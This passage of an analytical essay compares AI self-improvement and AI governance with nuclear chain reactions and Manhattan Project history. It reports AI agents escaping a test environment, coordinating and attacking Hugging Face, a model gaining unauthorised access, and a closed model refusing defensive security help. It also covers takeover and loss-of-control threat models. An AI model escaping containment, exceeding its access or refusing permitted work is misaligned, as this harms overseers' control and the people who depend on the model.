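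A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which conventional explosives drive together so that each fission might cause an average of 2.3 more (k = 2.3). Each generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times less than in graphite. At that rate, a single fission would take about 70 generations, or less than a millionth of a second, to grow into the roughly two trillion trillion fissions that destroyed Hiroshima. Someone who talks about AI "going critical" may mean only the sudden change in speed, but a listener who pictures a bomb will also imagine destruction on that scale.

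### The threshold argument

Alan Turing had used a pile to describe how a mind responds to an idea, and Yudkowsky used one to argue about evidence. Somebody who knew nothing about neutrons could have stacked layer after layer and found the pile slightly warmer but stable each time. They would naturally have expected the same from the next layer. That expectation fails at k = 1, even though the bricks are the same and the new layer is no bigger than the last. AI research might behave the same way. Better AI could help researchers a little for years, until a modest improvement makes the gains keep feeding one another. If so, a long record of stable behaviour is weak evidence about what happens past the threshold.

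Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that Fermi's experiment ended well because he knew what k was, how the rod changed it and why he should stop at 1.0006, and that inspectors could not have replaced that knowledge. By modern standards, the experiment was alarming. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had ordered a building for it outside Chicago, but construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the blocks. Nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood his reactor, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to pass the threshold without knowing where it was.

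They also respond to the objection that all growth eventually reaches a limit. They argue that the limit can still be high enough to be dangerous, just as a bullet's speed is limited but enough to pierce skin.

The threshold argument is a sound warning against extrapolation, but it does not show that AI research has such a threshold or that anyone is close to it. A pile also gives more warning than the argument implies. The neutron count levels off at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its reciprocal falls towards zero as the pile nears the threshold. Fermi's team knew when to expect criticality because they plotted a measurement of this kind as they added layers. Even an observer with no theory could have noticed that each layer raised the count more than the one before. The equivalent sign in AI would be improvements of the same size speeding up research by larger and larger amounts.

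The argument about knowledge fits the history less well. Fermi also took ordinary precautions. A physicist stood by with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held an emergency rod, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. He knew mainly how piles behaved at very low power. When the first full-scale plutonium reactor started up at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944, its power faded within a day. The reactor was producing xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons far more strongly than Fermi or anyone else on the project had expected. Luckily, the xenon lowered k. Engineers from DuPont, the company that built the reactor, had left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists wanted, and the extra fuel made up the loss.

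Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been wrong. They mention Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that was far more powerful than predicted because its designers thought one of the ingredients was inert. Their claim that AI developers know less than Fermi did is hard to dispute, and Hanford makes it more worrying, since even his understanding fell short when reactors got bigger. But Hanford also shows that a conventional safety margin can save a project when its experts have missed something.

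### A simple model of AI improving AI

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose one unit of progress in AI makes researchers productive enough to achieve k further units they otherwise wouldn't have. Those gains lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), the formula that describes the plateaus in Fermi's pile. A k of 0.5 doubles the original gain, and a k of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

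A total without a limit can still grow slowly. If k is 1.1 and each round takes six months, because companies need that long to train and release a new model, the gains double in size about every three and a half years. If a round takes a week, they double in less than two months.

Yudkowsky described three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each improvement takes far more computing power than the last. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he thought it had been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up economic growth while people have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 for prompt improvements, which an AI can make at once by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on more computers. Improvements that need new chip factories are more like delayed neutrons.

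Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote to the report that he was not arguing by analogy from the pile, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also pointed out a way in which AI looks more dangerous than uranium. Bricks do not push a control rod back out, but an AI pursuing a goal may look for a way around whatever people do to slow it down.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) developed a more careful version of the model. Its "reproduction number" compares two effects of a gain in AI's research ability. The gain makes later research more productive, but only as far as the benefit survives testing, training and release. It also leaves fewer easy discoveries, which makes further progress harder. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 20%, half of this survives, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The reproduction number is then 10 divided by 8, or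 1.25. Because this is above 1, the loop amplifies itself.

Burtsev also finds that spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily push the system across the threshold, and that laboratories that learn from one another can cross it together even if none would alone. For example, if each gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.6 of a further gain there and 0.5 at the other, their combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

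### Why k would not stay still

Materials and layout largely fix k in a pile until somebody moves a rod, but in research k can change as the work goes on. People usually find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Testing ideas also takes computing power, and a million AI researchers would have to share whatever chips their company owned. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back as a line of research runs out of ideas. The loop could still do harm before then. The Hiroshima bomb also dropped below the threshold as it blew itself apart, after splitting less than 2% of its uranium.

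The economist Robin Hanson argued from history that self-improvement usually stops early. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his 2008 blog exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he observed that people have always used tools to improve other tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but he wrote that these "storms" usually end soon and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

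Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team had working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding and broke up in the 1970s. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that success depended on how quickly a system could use its output to improve itself, and that Engelbart's team did this too slowly.

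Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method. He argued that any comparison is selective, so people have to choose among abstractions and should prefer those they have already tested on plenty of data, which for him meant economists' models of growth and innovation. Yudkowsky agreed that surface resemblances prove little, but he doubted that models of human economies would hold once something smarter than people was doing the research.

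Most later work has followed Hanson's methods, though it has not always reached his conclusions. Its models also have a threshold of 1, but this means something slightly different from the threshold in a pile. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether a 1% improvement in AI algorithms would speed up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, with the number of people and chips held constant. If it would, the growth rate keeps rising. If the speed-up is less than 1%, progress continues but its growth rate falls. A pile with a constant k above 1 has a constant doubling time, whereas I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would need doubling times that kept shrinking. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but Cunningham and colleagues' models show that it might not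 if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to measure the returns to research effort. A return of 1 means that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values below 1.

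They also used OpenAI's growth to estimate the return. The company's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models had grown about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, these figures imply a return of about 0.96.

Even that is probably too high for a loop that runs on software alone, since automation would multiply the researchers but not the chips. When Ho and Whitfill allowed for this, they divided every estimate by three, which put them all below 1. They had limited confidence in their data and their model, and wanted companies to run experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and seeing who made more progress.

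Whether AI could improve itself in a kind of chain reaction depends heavily on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their results suggested that labour could replace compute in one version of their model, but not in a second version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to take the second version seriously: much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs.

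Researchers also disagree about which kind of improvement limits the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the paper's simulations. If that is right, an AI that can do every research task may still need too much compute to run in the numbers that an explosion would require.

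By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had enough data for a rough calculation. They measured progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and thought this figure was rising. In the simple model, that corresponds loosely to a k of 0.6.

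### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two months later METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the most detailed outside study so far of the loop inside a company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

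Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

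Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence of a runaway loop, because it measures speed rather than k. A loop with a k of 0.5 also doubles progress, and then levels off. Fermi's neutron count rose every time he moved the rod, and he could not have known from a single reading soon after a move whether the count was about to level off. Burtsev made the same point more generally, writing that fast progress can happen below the threshold and that a system that has just passed it may look ordinary.

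Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the result was more significant than it sounded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that progress depends on training compute as well as software. To double the overall pace with compute growing as before, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, she settled on about ten times. She warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

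Her calculation can also support a calmer conclusion. If doubling the pace of progress takes ten times as much research labour, extra labour adds very little progress, and the next doubling may need a still larger increase. Whether the loop runs away depends on whether better models can keep supplying those increases.

In *Updates from METR report*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2026) divided the loop into three steps: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. The METR report persuaded him that the first step was much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second. The doubling counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute, but it cannot rule out a shortage of compute that appears only at several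 times today's pace. The third step also looked a bit stronger to him. He concluded that the evidence pointed towards accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasised that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as a sign that fully recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, but noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR's finding would be more convincing if that analysis were public.

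Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed of progress as its warning sign. According to Cotra, the threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. A speed threshold is practical because nobody can yet measure k with confidence, but a company that watches only speed could cross the threshold for k before noticing.

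### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project's scientists also had to consider a chain reaction that would have killed everyone. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists that Robert Oppenheimer called in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the fire would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell Compton, who was on holiday there. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

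Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, using assumptions that made ignition look easier than it probably was. The losses always exceeded the gains, so a fire could not sustain itself. Even so, they thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

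The "three in a million" figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was greater than about three in a million, and the calculations gave a slightly lower number. Compton's 1956 memoir doesn't include this figure. It describes a demand for a firm conclusion that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance of this. The 1946 report compares energies without giving a probability, and no known wartime calculation gives one. At best, three in a million was the risk Compton was prepared to accept, though people often repeat it as the risk physicists had calculated.

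People who worry about AI tell this story either as an example to follow or as a narrow escape. Yudkowsky praised the 1946 report in a 2008 blog post because it seemed to be written to find the answer rather than to reassure the public. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord discussed the calculation alongside the failed prediction at Castle Bravo and argued that such work was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on. In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students proposed that AI companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that the race to build superhuman AI ends with people losing control of the Earth. Tegmark put this probability at more than 90%.

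Sceptics can use the same story as a false alarm, in which brilliant people imagined the end of the world and a calculation showed they were wrong. That is a fair account of what happened in 1942, but the alarm ended because physicists could compare the heat gained with the heat lost. For self-improving AI, the corresponding comparison is between how much each gain adds to research and how much harder it makes the next gain. Some published estimates of this ratio are above 1 and others are below it.

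## Which features of AI does the comparison hide?

Hans Bethe could calm fears that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere with a calculation, partly because nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is trying to control it. An AI system may behave differently when someone tries to control it, and critics of the nuclear comparison have found many other differences. In *AI and the A-bomb*, written for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) charted ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. They judged the differences more significant.

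A difference between AI and nuclear technology weakens an argument only if the argument needs the two to be alike in that respect, so counting differences does not settle much. For example, chips are not radioactive. That is a serious problem for a plan to find hidden chips the way inspectors detect nuclear material, but it has no bearing on whether AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war.

### A bomb has no aims

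A warhead stays where it is until someone fires it, steals it or accidentally drops it. People who picture AI as a bomb therefore tend to think safety means keeping it in responsible hands and behind strong locks. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point observed that nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its creators. The essay found no nuclear equivalent of a misaligned system, since even the doomsday device feared during the Cold War was a crude mechanism with no will of its own.

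AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, already do things their makers neither asked for nor expected. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in April. The company learned that one of its models had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

Not everyone agrees that such a system has aims. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, insisted that so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". This disagreement makes little difference to containment. Either way, an agent that fails at one approach can try thousands of others, so the barriers around it have to withstand a long search for weaknesses.

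AI safeguards may have to constrain the model itself as well as the people using it, which weakens a popular comparison with nuclear locks. American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Klyman and Piliero quoted Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who said that AI needs an equivalent, a safety technology that you would want your competitors to use too. The reason for sharing applies just as well to AI, but the locks only have to stop people, because a warhead does not act on its own. A government could hold the only copy of a powerful model, guard it perfectly against thieves and still not control it.

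The same difference can also make AI safer than a bomb, because developers can train a model, unlike a warhead, to refuse many harmful requests.

### The same systems help and harm

Refusals can also get in the way of people with good reasons to ask. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was dealing with a break-in. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), the company asked for help from a closed model, one that its developer does not let others download. The model refused, as the leading closed models generally do when asked about hacking. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. Attackers and defenders need to know about the same flaws, so a rule against discussing them hinders both.

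Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but Klyman and Piliero argued that hard lines separate these from weapons. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The lines are slightly less hard than they claimed, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Still, inspectors can measure the difference. The fuel in most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90%.

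No comparable measurement separates a peaceful AI model from a dangerous one. Klyman and Piliero gave the example of a system that helps scientists design drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

A ban on AI would take away many more benefits than a ban on nuclear weapons. A country can give up nuclear weapons without its citizens losing medicines or tools that they use at work, but they would lose both if it gave up advanced AI. People who want restrictions therefore have to say which benefits they would give up, and for how much safety. Their opponents cannot defend the benefits as if they came from a separate, safer machine. Some harms may even come from ordinary, legal use rather than from an attack.

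General-purpose technologies also tend to change the world more slowly than bombs do. The Modern War Institute essay contrasted Hiroshima, whose effects were instant and visible to everyone, with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread. It cited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. AI has gained users far faster than electricity did, but even a billion people using chatbots would not mean that many firms had reorganised their work. If Ding is right, a government that puts all its effort into building the most powerful system first may be neglecting the more important task of getting AI widely used.

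### Companies make the decisions

The Manhattan Project is a misleading model for who controls AI development. Private firms worked on the project, but they worked for the government. DuPont, for example, could not sell the plutonium from Hanford to anyone else. AI companies own their models and choose their customers. Klyman and Piliero reported that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

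AI companies also release their products to the public. Two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

But Gibbons thought one nuclear idea fits AI companies quite well. The American president has "sole authority" over nuclear weapons, meaning he can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, some members of Congress have tried to limit it, and several other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Gibbons compared the president to company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who individually decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She acknowledged that a released model would do its harm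 less directly, when people later used it for malicious purposes, whereas a launch could kill multitudes in half an hour.

The parallel between a president and the head of an AI company is useful but not exact. Unlike a president, a company head is not elected by the public, but can be easier to overrule. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he was back within five days, which suggests that their power had limits too. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, while nobody can recall a launched missile.

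Evidence from 2026 supports the worry that a few people are deciding for everyone else. Marcus cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, some of OpenAI's models attacked other organisations, which had no say in that decision.

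A president could have slowed the bomb programme with an order, but a government that wants to slow AI first needs legal powers over private companies, such as the power to license them, audit them or make them pay for damage. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero proposed borrowing from space law to connect domestic and international governance. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to supervise them.

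### No instrument detects superintelligence

Soon after the secret Soviet test of 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials still refused to believe that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further evidence.

According to the essay, superintelligence would probably have no equivalent of those filters. Rival states would probably not know when one of them had built it, and people might take a long time to accept that it had happened, especially if the system did not match their idea of intelligence. Governments have already misjudged their rivals' progress. The essay's example is the shock in the United States when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced a strong model at low cost.

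Nuclear tests were not always easy to detect, either. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) described the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on testing. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many times a year inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits and the United States asked for seven. Daley noted that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A country can also build a bomb without testing it, as South Africa did. It made six and officially disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them.

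More importantly, a nuclear test is a definite event at a particular place and time, and better instruments can reduce the doubt about it. "Superintelligence" covers almost every kind of thinking, and a system could become superhuman at some kinds years before others, so two well-informed people could agree on all of a system's test results and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

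Any plan that depends on identifying the moment superintelligence arrives therefore needs something measurable to rely on instead, whether the plan is a treaty banning superintelligence, a threat to attack whoever builds it or a company's promise to stop just short of it. Daley considered an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Such declarations would be partly checkable because data centres are large and visible. But unlike a nuclear test, which shows what a bomb can do, a declaration would show only how much computing went into a model.

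### A warning that people read in different ways

Photographs of Hiroshima left no doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Klyman and Piliero described nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hoped that governments would regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe. According to several of the studies in Hatz's review, the lack of comparable agreement about the dangers of AI is an obstacle to creating an international agency.

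People interpreted the break-in at Hugging Face, a smaller event, in very different ways. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws. They got out of a test environment that was supposed to be closed, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems, doing limited immediate damage. OpenAI did not notice for several days. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

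METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and found that 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that more than 700 took part in the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had described an attempt to cheat on it.

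OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deception, also saw it as a warning about loss of control. He asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one.

Others blamed the company. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, told Muncaster that humans, not the AI, had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to keep going after warning signs appeared. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear power plants, pointed out to Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI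 had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further and argued that the alarm itself was a mistake. In his view, OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server, and journalists had uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products were.

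The first two readings are compatible. Poor security helps explain how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into another company, so the incident is evidence about the models as well as their managers. Higgins was right that a company can benefit from making its products sound powerful, but OpenAI also had to admit that it had lost track of them.

US officials and legislators responded quickly but in different ways. The president's technology adviser received a briefing, and the White House said it was monitoring the situation. Within two days of the disclosure, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, had introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Six members from both parties proposed independent security audits instead, according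 to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, citing Reuters, in *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026).

The administration preferred voluntary measures. It finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

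The European Union treated the incident as a matter of compliance. Its AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for information about this incident and a separate one involving an Anthropic model, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applied. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argued that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover the next one.

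Companies drew opposite lessons about open-weight models. Perrigo described how dozens of firms, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. Many of them urged the American government not to ban open-weight models, arguing that defenders need advanced AI they can inspect and run themselves. AI safety advocates worried that open models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks, and that users could remove the models' safeguards. Amodei opposed a ban but wanted government tests for every model, open or closed, above a certain level of ability.

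The phrase "warning shot" is part of the trouble. A ship's captain fires a warning shot as a message, and the other crew understands it. Nobody intended the July incident as a message, so people interpreted it themselves, and many took it as confirming what they already believed. Some people might never have heard about it. Booth reported that California and New York laws require companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An anonymous OpenAI employee told him that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

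Hiroshima also produced less agreement than this contrast implies. People agreed on what the bomb had done, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control and built its own bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. After the July incident, people did not even agree on what had gone wrong. Hiroshima did not unite governments, and the next AI accident may not either, so it would be safer to agree in advance on which events companies must report and what should happen afterwards.

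### Learning from what does not match

Hatz's defence, which is a reply to all these critics, is that nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and bold precedents without closely matching AI. As an example of an adapted concept, she cites Stafford and colleagues (2022), who combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race because competition over AI has features of both. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

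Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in the leader's advantage might fail for the same reason. This lesson doesn't depend on how similar the technologies are, because it is about how states react to offers from stronger rivals. Hatz adds that even a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI can be instructive if researchers work out why it would fail.

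Anyone who proposes an international monopoly over computing power today can cite the same plan as a precedent. But Hatz's reply works much better for some differences than for others.

| Difference | What the bomb suggests | What changes for AI | Does Hatz's reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Safety means keeping the weapon in the right hands | The owner may not control the system | Hardly |
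| Uses | A ban costs the public little | Restrictions also remove benefits | Partly |
| Builders | The government can give an order | It first needs powers over companies | Mostly |
| Detection | Rivals will know when someone succeeds | Agreements need something else to measure | Yes |
| Demonstration | A disaster will bring agreement | Rules cannot wait for a shared shock | Partly |

The nuclear comparison works best for detection. Daley used the 1963 test ban negotiations to ask how much doubt a government would tolerate, and described his analogy as "methodological, not strategic". He could learn from the test ban without assuming that a training run resembles an explosion. Similarly, Gibbons used the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons to help describe the power of company heads, without assuming that their role is the same as a president's.

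The reply is less convincing when it comes to AI's many uses. Researchers who saw that they could not separate civilian from military AI turned to chips, which was useful. But people who start by thinking about weapons tend to ask how to restrict a technology, and may not consider how to share its benefits until later.

AI has had no shared demonstration like the bomb, which is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes the precedent of 1946 will get bold proposals considered. According to Hatz's own review, Zaidi and Dafoe found that leaders seriously considered radical plans between 1944 and 1951 because of the bomb's spectacular effect and a widespread sense of crisis. Governments that copy those plans today cannot reproduce that shock.

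Her reply helps least with systems that act on their own. Nuclear strategists developed detailed theories about what leaders will risk and what states can hide from one another, but they didn't need a theory of weapons that pursue goals. Even Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for passing on the authority to launch if an attack cut off the leadership, was built to carry out a procedure people had chosen in advance. Comparing AI with the bomb can make this gap obvious, but researchers have to study how AI systems behave to fill it.

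## Does the comparison favour sudden catastrophe over gradual loss of control?

People who imagine nuclear danger usually imagine an explosion, which happens at a particular moment, after somebody has crossed a threshold, and divides history into before and after. Critics of nuclear framing argue that this picture shapes threat models for AI (accounts of what could go wrong and how). Someone who thinks of AI risk this way will watch for the day an AI system takes over and assume that things are fine until then. They may overlook the possibility that people lose control over several decades, with no single day on which it happens.

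The criticism combines three claims: sudden scenarios dominate thinking about AI risk, nuclear imagery helped cause this, and the emphasis is a mistake. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, researchers might worry about sudden takeover for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, and their worry might be justified.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord used "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" rather than several misfortunes that add up to something terrible, and called an existential catastrophe the point where humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this passage as a clear statement of the conventional view. She calls this decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms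 gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her reading of Ord is slightly unfair, because an event can be decisive even if it takes thirty years. In the same book, Ord discussed societies that drift into a future nobody wants because market competition or other pressures leave them unable to change course. But someone looking for a decisive event will probably have in mind one they could notice at the time.

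Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into almost any household device. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate.

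Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change and to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition to the arsenals slightly raises international tension. Nuclear history can therefore illustrate slow risks as well as sudden ones. A small yearly chance of nuclear war also adds up. If it were 1%, the chance of at least one war in 50 years would be about 40%, but the harm would still come all at once. In her scenario, the earlier damage also matters, because it makes the final shock much harder to survive.

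One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it does little to show that societies cannot recover.

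Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack made a related criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), in response to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. *Today's AI Threat*, a summary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, says they thought that people who equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack were using an early Cold War analogy and ignoring what experts had learned since. They suggested comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail in countries that were not bombed. They thought disinformation and polarising social media algorithms had already started similar chains of disruption. They also warned that all-or-nothing thinking had produced some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

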